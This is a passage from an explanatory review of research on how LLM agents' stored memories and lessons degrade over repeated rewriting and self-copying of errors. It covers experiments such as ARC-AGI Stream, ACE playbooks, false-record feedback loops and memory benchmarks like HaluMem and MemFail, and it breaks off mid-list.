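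A good starting memory did not prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful ALFWorld trajectories, and Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with them. The much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote the memory 200 times as new batches arrived. Qwen's score fell to 22, compared with 19 without memory. By then, 21 of the 38 lessons opened with the same advice about switching on a desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks. The tip about cooling had disappeared. Because a weaker model was overwriting a stronger one's work, a single capable model revising its own notes would probably do less damage.

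### Nineteen puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve

Failed or confusing trajectories could also produce bad lessons, so Zhang and colleagues built a test in which the material was known to be good. ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and must infer the rule. Their version, ARC-AGI Stream, generates puzzles from six families and seven skills. The family determines which objects change, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and the skill determines how they change, such as recolouring or mirroring. The solver writes a short Python program, and each training puzzle can come with a correct program.

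The agent has two stores, one for episodes (complete puzzles with their solutions) and one for general lessons. At each step it can retain an episode, delete an entry or consolidate episodes into a lesson. In the "Force" condition it has to consolidate every time and cannot keep the episodes. In "Auto" it chooses among the three actions, and in a third condition it can only retain and delete. Because the experimenters know each puzzle's family, they can see when a lesson combines puzzles from different families.

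The best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model received them one at a time with their correct solutions and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds through the set, or 190 updates, it solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. When it consolidated all 19 together, it stayed at or near 100%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles failed, but elsewhere the paper gives it as the share solved, which is closer to the plotted result.)

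In one run, the memory held a single lesson after ten rounds, to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. The model then faced a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It wrote an eight-line program that got all ten test grids right when it worked without memory, but with memory it looked for a frame, hollowed out the contents and got none right.

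The fall from 100% to 52.6% probably exaggerates the damage. The puzzles were chosen because the model had solved them, and some of those successes may have been lucky. If so, part of the fall is regression to the mean, which also complicated the imagination studies. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the one-pass memory averaged 70.0% on the 19 puzzles and the streamed memory averaged 55.8%, which reduced the gap from about 47 points to 14.

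They also tested a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After round 1 | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After round 10 | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The loss of 20 points by round 10 is better evidence than the original result, because the comparison no longer assumes a perfect score without memory. The last column shows that eleven puzzles went unsolved in all ten attempts in round 1, which the average hides. A puzzle that the model solves half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of going unsolved ten times in a row, so luck can't explain eleven of them. The average barely moved because the model did better on the other 22 puzzles, solving them about 83% of the time. The first round of lessons had made it more reliable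 on some kinds of puzzle but unable to solve others.

### What the raw records preserved

On 50 new puzzles from the same families as the training puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory. It averaged 76.6% with the raw training puzzles and their solution code in its context, and 70.4% with solutions described in ordinary language. Neither score declined as more examples were added. With lessons that it had to update after every puzzle, it scored 51.8% after 100 updates and 43.2% after 400. By then, the lessons improved its score by only 4.6 points over having no memory, compared with 38 points for the raw puzzles and code.

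Six families and seven skills make only 42 combinations, so the raw store probably contained a solution of the same kind that could be adapted for most new puzzles. Real work might favour raw records less than this test does.

The results on other tasks are more mixed. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 91.1% of the time with all the trajectories in context, compared with 57.1% to 75.3% for three methods that distilled lessons and 51.6% for no memory. On AppWorld, the best lessons beat the trajectories for two of four models. A model had already summarised or restructured each trajectory in these tests, so they compare rewriting each episode once, separately, with combining many episodes into shared lessons.

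To find out which part of the process caused the loss on ARC-AGI Stream, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
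| Keep the raw solutions | 76.6% |

They conclude that in-place rewriting does the most damage, but the table supports this only in part. Banning edits while allowing deletion gained 21 points, but banning both gained only 7, about the size of the variation between runs. With both banned, hiding the earlier lessons from the model while it wrote gained another 20 points, which suggests that reading a poor lesson also makes the next one worse. But with batches of eight puzzles, hiding the earlier lessons made the results slightly worse in most comparisons, and the store grew until it no longer fitted in the context window. Even the best of these variants scored below the raw code, so some information was lost when the model first wrote each lesson.

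Updating less often helped. With batches of 32 puzzles, forced consolidation ended at 59.0% without a steady decline. Letting the agent decide when to consolidate was less reliable. According to the abstract, agents with that choice doubled the accuracy of those forced to consolidate, but in the ten-run averages they were 6 points ahead with single puzzles, 8 points behind with batches of 8, and 4 points behind with batches of 32. The retained episodes seem to matter more than the choice. The solver got nearly all of the benefit from reading only the episodes that an Auto agent had kept, but with only the lessons it did no better than without memory.

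### Agents that manage their own memory

A more capable agent with full control of its memory might avoid these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete anything in their memory through OpenCode, a general coding agent, and set each model to its maximum reasoning budget.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Updates at peak | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
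| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models ended below their peak. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished 10 points below their score without memory, and GLM 5.2 finished level with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, although a caption in the paper describes all four models as falling to or below that level.

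Measuring a decline from the peak also exaggerates it through regression to the mean, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle better than its score without memory. The same problem affects a wider test of seven memory systems, including Mem0, LangMem and Letta. Every system fell from its peak in at least one setting, but no later score can be higher than the peak, so noise alone can produce a drop. Falls of 22 points on 50 puzzles are hard to explain by chance alone, but a tester should choose in advance which rounds to compare and repeat the run.

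### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes for the decline, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best supported explanation is that the model groups different kinds of tasks together before it generalises. In one ARC-AGI run, GPT-5.4 had to turn a puzzle about keeping the objects inside a frame into a lesson. The lesson it wrote also included searching for an object of the same shape outside the frame and marking the centre of its match. These steps resemble parts of two other puzzle families, and no family combines them. Counts of the model's actions show that it often merged puzzles from different families when it had to consolidate at every step. On ALFWorld, consolidating each type of task separately gave better memories than mixing them, and mixed batches made streamed memories decline faster. The model can recognise the families if it has time,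 since it eventually stored clean examples of all six when it could keep episodes, but only after 568 puzzles.

Lessons also stop working because revision removes the details of when they apply. One ALFWorld lesson began as advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another, such as a book with a lamp. By the 80th update it had become advice to choose the simplest action that advances the current subgoal, and by the 200th it was a list of general maxims about checking prerequisites and minimising travel. The memory system counted votes for each lesson and kept the count when the text changed, so this lesson rose from 28 votes to 99 even though its original advice was gone.

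A lesson without its conditions can also do harm. One WebShop lesson was to keep going to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, but it didn't specify when to stop if none did. Removing that lesson raised the success rate, because agents had been paging through results without buying anything. This is stronger evidence than an example of bad wording because the rest of the memory stayed the same.

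Other work supports this explanation. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added single lessons to an agent's memory and tested them on four sets of cases: the original task, similar tasks, tasks that look similar but need something else, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but hurt performance on the lookalikes. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and narrowing the scope of some harmful lessons made them useful. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-driven research, describes an agent that learned to choose the simplest of several nearly tied models. On a new task, this habit led it to remove the variables the task depended on.

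The third proposed cause is that a narrow stream of tasks makes lessons too specific. When the model repeatedly consolidated puzzles from one family, it kept solving those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. An ALFWorld memory also contained an overly specific lesson for tasks that involve heating something and putting it away. The lesson was to place the hot mug in the cabinet, although such tasks also involve other objects and places. But this memory came from a mixed stream of tasks, so it doesn't show that narrow input causes such lessons.

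Narrow input can also have the opposite effect and make a lesson too vague. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while seeing a single puzzle, in which the largest object changes colour. The first version mentioned maximum size, but the last mentioned only the maximum of some "derived per-object numeric attribute", so a solver could no longer know what to measure. A tester should therefore try both variations of the practised task and tasks of other kinds.

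### Context collapse and itemised edits

Lessons can also disappear all at once. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked an AppWorld run of Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites its whole playbook at each update. After 60 updates, the playbook had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In what they call context collapse, the next update cut the playbook to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no playbook.

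This is only one case, but a similar one occurred on ALFWorld, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one in a single update. The text shrank from 48,506 characters to 1,960, and Qwen3.5-27B completed 24 of 48 tasks, down from 37.

As a remedy, Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose ACE, a system that never asks a model to rewrite the whole playbook. The playbook is a list of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often a model judged it helpful or harmful. One model role attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns these into a few new items. An ordinary program then adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates, so an update can add a bad item but cannot erase the others.

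On AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V3.1 learning as it worked, ACE averaged 59.5%, Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9% and the agent without either 42.4%. ACE's advantage depended on reliable feedback. On FiNER, a task of labelling items in financial documents, the model alone scored 70.7%. ACE raised that to 76.7% with access to the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them.

Lessons can still be harmful when collapse is prevented. Pham and colleagues built three ACE playbooks for each of eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, varying only the order of the tasks and the randomness of the model's output. In one combination on AppWorld, the agent scored 78.4 without a playbook and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks. In another combination, one playbook lowered the score by 69.6 points. No model had repeatedly rewritten these lessons, so the harm came from the lessons as first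 written and from how they worked together.

*Hippo* (2026) goes further and attributes the decline to a lack of consolidation. In its baseline, performance rose as the agent accumulated experience, then fell below that of an agent without memory. The paper notes that an agent can reach the right result through faulty reasoning and draw a lesson that may mislead it on later tasks. This is consistent with the stable results for raw solutions on ARC-AGI Stream, because those solutions were known to be correct. But an archive of an agent's own attempts needs a way to remove bad entries.

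*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) let a model revise, merge and delete ACE's items as well as add them. Final accuracy rose from 53.6% to 59.7% on FiNER and from 70.0% to 80.5% on Formula, a test of financial calculations. The system also checked past failures against the correct answers, so the gain may have come from better evidence as much as from the editing.

### Testing lessons before keeping them

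Several newer methods allow consolidation but control when a change becomes permanent. The simplest methods do this with prompt instructions. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), the consolidation prompt allows the account of past events to become less detailed each time but requires every detail of established knowledge to be kept. This guards against gradual erosion, but it would also preserve bad lessons.

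Changing the solver's instructions can limit the damage after a memory has degraded. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimiser on a memory that had been through ten rounds, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt was an instruction to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples, so much of the recovery came from relying less on the memory.

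Tang and colleagues test each lesson before storing it. They write it as a hypothesis with a condition, a change in behaviour and an expected result, then add it to a temporary copy of the agent. For the WebShop lesson about turning pages, the condition might be that no product on the current page fits the request. The lesson becomes permanent only if it passes three tests:

- Average gain on tasks it should help with ≥ η
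- Share of failures on cases designed to expose overgeneralisation ≤ δ
- Average damage on tasks the agent could already do ≤ β

The developer sets the three thresholds. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the system narrows its condition once and tests it again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson. Across tests on websites, apps, tools and long-term memory, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful. The method directly targets the loss of conditions, but the test no longer applies to a stored lesson if a later rewrite drops its condition.

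A gate can also produce lessons that work on new tasks. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a model wrote skills based on 16 tasks, and the system screened them on 12 others. The agent's success rose by 9 to 17 points on 86 tasks that neither step had used. The gain disappeared where the new tasks lacked the kind of failure the skills addressed.

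Pham and colleagues instead measure the lessons after the playbook has grown. Their method, Randomized Block Curation, sorts the lessons into eight blocks by topic, because a single lesson rarely changes the success rate enough to detect. For every practice task, it includes or leaves out each block at random. The estimated effect of a block is then:

effect = average success with the block − average success without it

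Because each block is included at random, the other blocks are equally likely to be present on both sides of the subtraction, so one set of practice runs measures the effects of all eight. On pass-or-fail tasks, 400 runs give each estimate a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points. The method keeps the blocks with a positive effect and repeats this for several playbooks. It then uses fresh practice tasks to choose among the trimmed playbooks, the full ones and no playbook.

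Agents scored an average of 66.9 with the chosen playbook, 55.5 with a full one and 54.1 with none, across two memory systems, three models and three benchmarks. When the agent itself picked the lessons to keep, the score was 53.8. With ACE, the method never scored more than 0.8 points below having no playbook, and it still beat both the full playbook and no playbook after the playbooks had grown for twice as long. However, the method does not repair the lessons, and it needs practice tasks that resemble the agent's later work and that a program can score. An assistant that helps one person with varied requests may have few such tasks.

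## Agents that copy their own stored errors

A memory store that only adds records avoids the losses of repeated summarising, but it can still become less accurate. Suppose one record wrongly gives the deadline for Dana's payroll file as 15 April. When someone asks about the deadline, the agent finds that record, answers "15 April" and stores the answer. The store now holds two records with the wrong date, so the next search is more likely to find one. After ten more questions, a dozen records may give the wrong date because of one mistake, even though no model has edited an entry.

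When an agent copies an error from its memory, each copy looks like evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory and traced them to its answers. Distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with control edits, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the model had to diagnose these failures without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of them. With feedback, it mostly attributed them to the answering step, because the record it had cited seemed to support the answer.

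An agent's actions can also carry an error from one stored rule to the next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A faulty rule affects how the agent does a task, and the agent then uses the log of that task to write a new rule with the same fault. Deleting the first rule leaves the log and the later rules in place. They therefore tested an agent that keeps its logs but writes fresh guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, this agent succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that kept only logs and 49.3% for one that kept logs and rules. Storing the rules evidently lowered the success rate, but the only evidence that reproduced errors were the cause is an association between earlier and later rules.

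### Memories that move towards the last recall

People's memories can also shift towards their own earlier mistakes. In *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, Bridge and Paller (2012) had 12 people learn the positions of 180 objects on a screen. On the second day, the participants placed 120 of the objects from memory, without feedback. On the third day, they placed all 180. Of the 120 objects they had placed on both days, 69% ended up closer to the second-day position than to the correct one. The average distance was 3.59 cm from the second-day position and 4.92 cm from the correct one.

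Recall also improved people's memory, since on the third day they placed these objects more accurately than objects they had not seen on the second day. An agent's loop can likewise reinforce correct memories, because a correct answer adds a correct record.

The parallel is weaker for the cause of the errors. Bridge and Paller could not rule out that some memories had already shifted before the second day, in which case both placements would reflect the same old error. They also could not tell whether recall changed the original memory or created a second one that competed with it. In an agent whose store only grows, the original record stays unchanged, and the error gains influence as copies of it accumulate. A tester can count these copies if each stored answer lists the records it came from.

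### How often an agent copies what it retrieves

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop with a deliberately simple store. The store starts with ten records about one invented fact, such as a company's revenue of 68.91 million. Some records give the true figure, and the others give it with one digit changed. At each step, a program picks eight records at random, the model answers a question about the fact, and the program adds the answer as a new record. After 150 steps, the store has 160 records.

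| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of records in the store |
| f | Share of the store that is false |
| k | Number of records retrieved for each question (8) |
| j | Number of false records among those retrieved |
| φ | False share of the retrieved records, j ÷ k |
| γ(φ) | Copy function: the chance of a false answer when a share φ of the retrieved records is false |
| γₑ(f) | The same chance averaged over all the sets of records that the search might return |

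(The paper's introduction describes n as the number of records retrieved, but its formulas use n for the size of the store.)

A false answer changes the false share from f to (nf + 1) ÷ (n + 1), and a true answer changes it to nf ÷ (n + 1). The average change is therefore:

average change in f = (γₑ(f) − f) ÷ (n + 1)

The paper approximates the denominator as n. With or without this approximation, the share of stored entries that are false tends to rise when the agent's answers are false more often than the entries are.

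The first few steps can be worked out by hand for Gemma 3 27B, which starts with nine false records and one true one. This model gave a false answer 10% of the time when six of the eight retrieved records were false, 93% of the time when seven were, and every time when all eight were. A random choice of eight records out of ten includes the true one 80% of the time, so the chance of a false first answer is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1, or 94%. The same method gives the later rows.

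| Answers so far | False records | True records | False share | Chance that the next answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 90% | 94% |
| One true | 9 | 2 | 82% | 51% |
| Two true | 9 | 3 | 75% | 28% |
| One false | 10 | 1 | 91% | 95% |
| Two false | 11 | 1 | 92% | 95% |

Two true answers at the start make the next one probably true as well, whereas false answers hardly change the odds. Two of Gemma's actual runs show this. Each began by retrieving seven false records out of eight. In one run, Gemma answered correctly in 148 of 150 steps, and the store ended up 7% false. In the other, it answered falsely, and the store ended up 99% false.

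The paper's formula for γₑ treats the eight records as independent draws, a poor approximation when the store has only ten. It would give an 80% chance of a false first answer and predict that the false share falls. By this formula, four of the five models should drift towards the truth from this start, and Chen and colleagues were puzzled that these models often ended up with false stores. With exact draws and copy rates from their larger sample, only two of the five would drift towards the truth, and only slightly, so the approximation seems to explain part of the puzzle.

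### The threshold for a single error

The threshold is easiest to see in a store with one false record among n. The search finds it with probability k ÷ n, and the agent then copies it with probability γ(1/k). The false share is 1 ÷ n, so it tends to rise if:

(k ÷ n) × γ(1/k) > 1 ÷ n, or γ(1/k) > 1/k

An agent that retrieves eight records will tend to multiply a lone false record if it copies that record more than 12.5% of the time, and to dilute it below that rate. This threshold does not depend on the size of the store.

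Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, with another real capital as the false answer. In 360 runs that started 10% false, the threshold correctly predicted the direction of change 353 times (98%). Two things make this result less impressive. They measured the copy rate in the same runs they used it to predict. Also, only about 19 of the 360 stores ended mostly false, so predicting that every store would become less false would have been right about 94% of the time.

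The copy function also depends on the conditions in which it is measured. When the researchers measured it from three starting histories, it underestimated by an average of 28 percentage points how often all five models would end with mostly false stores. With 22 histories, it predicted the results for 22 others to within 7 or 8 points.

Predictions are less reliable when the starting share of false records changes. In stores that began 90% false, Gemma copied a lone false record only 3% of the time. At that rate, nearly every store that began 10% false should have become cleaner, but 10 of 20 ended mostly false. This is probably because Gemma, in the stores that began 90% false, saw a lone false record only after it had already been favouring the truth. Testers should therefore measure copying in stores with the same starting share as the stores they want to make predictions about.

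### Mostly clean or mostly false

In the main experiment, five open models each ran on 44 histories that began 90% false. Of the 220 resulting stores, 39 ended at most 31% false, 173 ended at least 51% false, and 8 fell in between. The average final false share was 79%, but only 18 stores finished within 10 points of it. The highest possible false share was 159 out of 160, because the one true record from the start always remained.

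The researchers expected fewer than half the stores to end up mostly false with two more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, but all 20 did with Claude and 14 of 20 did with GPT-4o. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so the result does not establish how current agents would behave.

Prior knowledge offers more protection. The models could not know the invented facts, so when all eight retrieved records were false, they had little basis for any other answer. With real capitals, they copied a unanimous false answer 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. For the two models tested on both kinds of fact, when 90% of the records in a store were false at the start, 76% of stores about invented facts ended mostly false, compared with 17% of stores about real ones. Much of what an agent stores about a user or project, such as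 a deadline, is closer to the invented facts because no model could have learned it in training.

Such a store may still hold the right answer when an agent gives a wrong one. With the share of false records fixed at 90%, four models answered correctly 13% to 23% of the time. When each model had eight attempts at a question, each with a new random selection of records, at least one attempt was correct for 63% to 75% of the questions. Repeating the search this way helps a tester tell whether a fact is missing or just outnumbered by false copies.

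### Verified answers work best early

Chen and colleagues tried four ways of keeping stores free of errors. The first was to insert 15 verified true answers over the 150 steps. They varied the timing of the insertions but not the number.

| When the verified answers arrived | Stores that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

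A true record makes more difference in a small store. If nine of a store's first ten records are false, adding 15 true ones at the start lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. If the agent has already stored 135 more false answers, the same 15 records lower the false share only from 99% to 90%. Early records also affect every later answer. In another test, adding 45 verified answers at the end left as many stores mostly false as adding none.

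The percentages in the table are rough because each comes from only 15 runs on three histories. Without verification, the share of stores that ended mostly false was 47% with three histories but 79% with 44. The ranking of verification schedules was more consistent, since early verification also worked best on the 44 histories with 45, 75 or 120 verified answers. The experiment had only one topic, so "early" means soon after the agent starts recording a topic. An agent that has been running for a year can still check the first few things it records about a new client.

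### Why a consistency check helped the false majority

The second method stored an answer only if it agreed with most of the retrieved records. This helped or made no difference when stores began 10% false. When they began 90% false, every random selection of eight records contained at least seven false ones, so the check rejected each correct answer and admitted each false one. The check raised the average final share of false records in three models from 73%, 75% and 93% to above 99% in all three. Without the check, Gemma could recover by storing a couple of true answers near the start, but the check rejected those answers.

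That check was flawed because the agent had written nearly all the records it consulted. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a check that uses outside evidence instead, asking a model several times whether the conversation explicitly supports a new memory. On an artificial test where half the candidate memories were false, it cut the share of false memories in the store to 1.2% and kept every correct fact. The paper calls this close to a best case because the conversations were short and the errors obvious. On a harder test based on LoCoMo, where support is often implicit or spread over many turns, the check kept only 58% of the correct facts.

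Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, apply a similar idea to lessons. Two different models attempt a task, and a third proposes lessons from their attempts. The first two then check each lesson against the task's rules and results, and both must approve it. On customer-service tasks with at least one failed attempt, 5% of the stored lessons endorsed a mistake, compared with 22% when one agent reflected on its own work. The extra attempts probably account for part of this difference, since a method that compared four attempts by one model reached 11% without outside reviewers. But the review also helped by itself, rejecting 88% of the wrong lessons and keeping 82% of the correct ones when applied to a fixed set of proposed lessons.

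The other two methods that Chen and colleagues tried did not consistently help when most of the records in a store were false at the start. One replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the agent's own previous answer. The other labeled each record with its source, which reduced the share of mostly false stores in only two of five models. Source labels can help only if they indicate which records are likely to be true, and here the agent's own records were no more or less reliable than what it had read.

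*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that grade their own work, store a score with each past episode, and use the scores to decide which episodes to trust. If an agent scores a wrong solution too highly, it will treat that solution as a good example on later tasks.

### What changes with a real search

Few memory products pick records at random. When Chen and colleagues picked them by embedding similarity instead, stores were more likely to stay mostly true or mostly false, as they had started. The share that ended up mostly false fell from 53% to 3% among stores that began 10% false, and rose from 93% to 100% among those that began 90% false.

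The search returned the same eight records at all 59 consecutive steps that the researchers checked, whereas the random selection changed every time. New answers entered the store, but the agent rarely read them. Ranking by similarity also could not favour the true records, because the question asked for a revenue figure but did not contain one. Ranking by shared words or by shared three-character sequences did not separate true records from false ones at all.

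The researchers then fixed some of the eight places and filled the rest at random. Of the stores that began 10% false, 45% ended mostly false with no places fixed, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with eight. The researchers' explanation was that the outcome depends on how much the number of false records varies between searches, but this failed the test they had set for it in advance. Testing the loop with the search that the product uses is therefore safer than adjusting the random-search results by formula.

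The results also apply only to stores that never delete anything. A program that removes old or duplicate records may remove the last true one, which repeated searching can't recover, or it may remove false copies before they spread. To measure the damage done by the loop, a tester should run it with the product's own deletion rules and compare the results with those of a control run that answers the same questions without storing the answers.

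### How many runs a comparison needs

Most stores end near one extreme or the other. About four in five end mostly false, and most of the rest end mostly clean. A tester should therefore plot every final result and report how many fall on each side. Readers given only the average of 79% would think that stores usually end about four-fifths false.

The 150 answers in a run are not independent, and runs can also be related to each other. Chen and colleagues ran all five models on the same histories. Every model ended up with a false store on some histories and a clean one on others. In one set of runs, differences between histories seemed to explain 2% of the variation with three histories and 69% with nine.

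The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of models run on each history, and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a history. With five models and a correlation of 0.69, D is about 3.75, so 45 runs carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole histories, each with all its runs.

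The same figure gives the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two shares at the 5% significance level, each group needs up to about 3.9 ÷ d² independent runs. That is 44 runs for a difference of 30 percentage points and 98 for 20. For the 30-point difference, a tester with one model can run each of 44 histories once. A tester who runs five models on every history needs 44 × 3.75, or 165 runs on 33 histories. The additional models show whether a result holds more widely, but they add little precision for the number of runs they require.

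Comparing two memory systems on the same histories takes far fewer histories, because a difficult history affects both systems. The researchers measured design effects of 1.14 to 1.47 for these comparisons. Even at 1.47, testing five models on 13 histories would be enough to detect a difference of 30 points. Three histories are too few however large the effect, because all three will favour the same system by chance a quarter of the time.

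## What long-horizon memory benchmarks measure

Most published scores for agent memory come from benchmarks that give every memory system the same conversations and questions. A wrong answer shows that something failed between the conversation and the reply. To attribute the error to distortion that built up over time, a tester needs to know how many times the system rewrote its memory, what the stored text contained and which step introduced the error.

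### One score at the end

Much of the later work builds on two designs from 2024. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of conversations, each between two invented people. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, over up to 32 sessions. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) uses chats between a user and an assistant, and each of its 500 questions has its own history. The evidence for an answer lies in up to six sessions, and unrelated sessions pad the history to about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million tokens, or 500 sessions, in the long version. The system receives the sessions in order and gets the question after the last session.

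Neither design controls how often a system rewrites its memory. On the long version of LongMemEval, a system that rewrites its whole memory after every session does so 500 times, while one that only adds records never does. Each receives a single accuracy score. In an early test with easier histories, GPT-4o answered 91.8% of questions correctly when it read the history directly and 57.7% when it relied on ChatGPT's memory. The lower score doesn't show whether ChatGPT failed to store the facts, altered them or failed to find them.

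Wu and colleagues examined one step of rewriting. Reducing the conversations to separate facts about the user lost information, which lowered overall accuracy, but it helped with questions that combined several sessions. They tested only one reduction, so their results don't measure how losses grow over repeated rewrites.

Both benchmarks also include questions about things nobody mentioned, which work like lures. LongMemEval has 30, and one is about how many fish are in the user's 30-gallon tank, when the user has only mentioned tanks of 10 and 20 gallons. LoCoMo has a larger share, but researchers often leave them out. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) drops 446 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions because they fall outside the usual comparison, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) drops them because most competing systems do not support them. These questions are the most likely to catch a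 confabulated detail, so a good LoCoMo score without them may reveal little about confabulation.

A third benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, covers a wider range of tasks. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) give an agent long texts in chunks, tell it to memorise them, and ask 2,071 questions once it has received everything. Many questions share a history, so the agent doesn't have to build a new memory for each one.

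One part, called FactConsolidation, is a long list of numbered statements in which a later statement can replace an earlier one. On questions that depended on one fact, scores ranged from 7% for Zep to 78% for GPT-5-mini with the history in its context window, and Mem0 scored 18%. On questions that depended on several facts, GPT-5-mini scored 28% and no other system scored above 7%.

The number of writes differed between systems in this test. Hu and colleagues used chunks of 512 tokens for most systems but 4,096 for Mem0, Zep and two others, to save money. A history of 262,000 tokens therefore takes about 512 writes with the smaller chunks and 64 with the larger ones. Hu and colleagues also tested different chunk sizes and found that smaller chunks can improve retrieval, especially when the system searches by embedding. For a system that rewrites its memory at every chunk, changing the chunk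 size is close to a test of accumulation, because it changes the number of rewrites but not the history. But smaller chunks also make the search more precise, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

### Checking what the system stored

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, test what a memory system stores as well as how it answers questions. They invented 20 users, generated years of conversation for each, and labelled 14,948 pieces of information in those conversations. The Medium version averages about 160,000 tokens per user, and the Long version adds irrelevant dialogue to reach a million. After each session that contains labelled information, GPT-4o compares the new memory entries with the labels, checks whether the system updated any facts that changed, and scores the system's answers to any questions attached to that session. In some sessions, the assistant mentions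 something false about the user and the user doesn't react, which tests whether the system wrongly stores it.

The table shows results on the Medium version, from before Mem0 stopped editing its entries.

| System | Labelled facts stored | Traps ignored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
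| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Omission was by far the most common error. Wrong updates were only 0.4% to 1.2% of the updates that the systems should have made, but most systems made few updates. As a share of the updates they did make, wrong ones were 0.7% for MemOS, 1.7% for Mem0, 6.6% for Supermemory and 9.6% for Memobase.

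The trap score has a similar weakness, since a system that stores nothing ignores every trap. On the Long version, Mem0's score on traps rose to 87.7% while the share of labelled facts it stored fell to 3.2%.

HaluMem's accuracy score for stored entries probably understates how many are true. Mem0 scored 60.9% overall, but the 10,556 of its 16,291 entries that matched a labelled fact averaged 86.3%, so the other 5,735 must have averaged only about 14%. Either nearly all of those were false, or the judge also marked down true entries that nobody had labelled as worth keeping. The second explanation seems likely, because the task penalises irrelevant memories as well as fabricated ones.

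HaluMem can miss errors introduced by rewriting because its judge examines entries just after the session that produced them. If an entry is correct after session 3 and a later rewrite makes it wrong, the benchmark detects the error only when a later question or update happens to involve the same fact. Chen, Niu and colleagues describe errors as accumulating, but they observed errors passing from extraction to updating to answers and did not follow individual entries from round to round.

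*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead divides any memory system into three operations: summarising a conversation, storing the summary alongside existing entries, and retrieving entries to answer a question. Each of its five datasets tests one or two of these operations. One contains rules with conditions, which a summary can easily drop. Another contains compatible preferences that look contradictory, such as liking both pizza and ramen, which a system might wrongly merge or overwrite. A third requires the agent to link facts from separate conversations.

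After each answer, a model judge receives the correct answer, the whole store and the retrieved entries. It runs the following checks in order and assigns the error to the first one that fails.

1. Does any trace of the information appear in the store? If not, this is a storage error.
2. Did the critical details survive? If not, this is a summary error.
3. Did the search return the entry? If not, this is a retrieval error.
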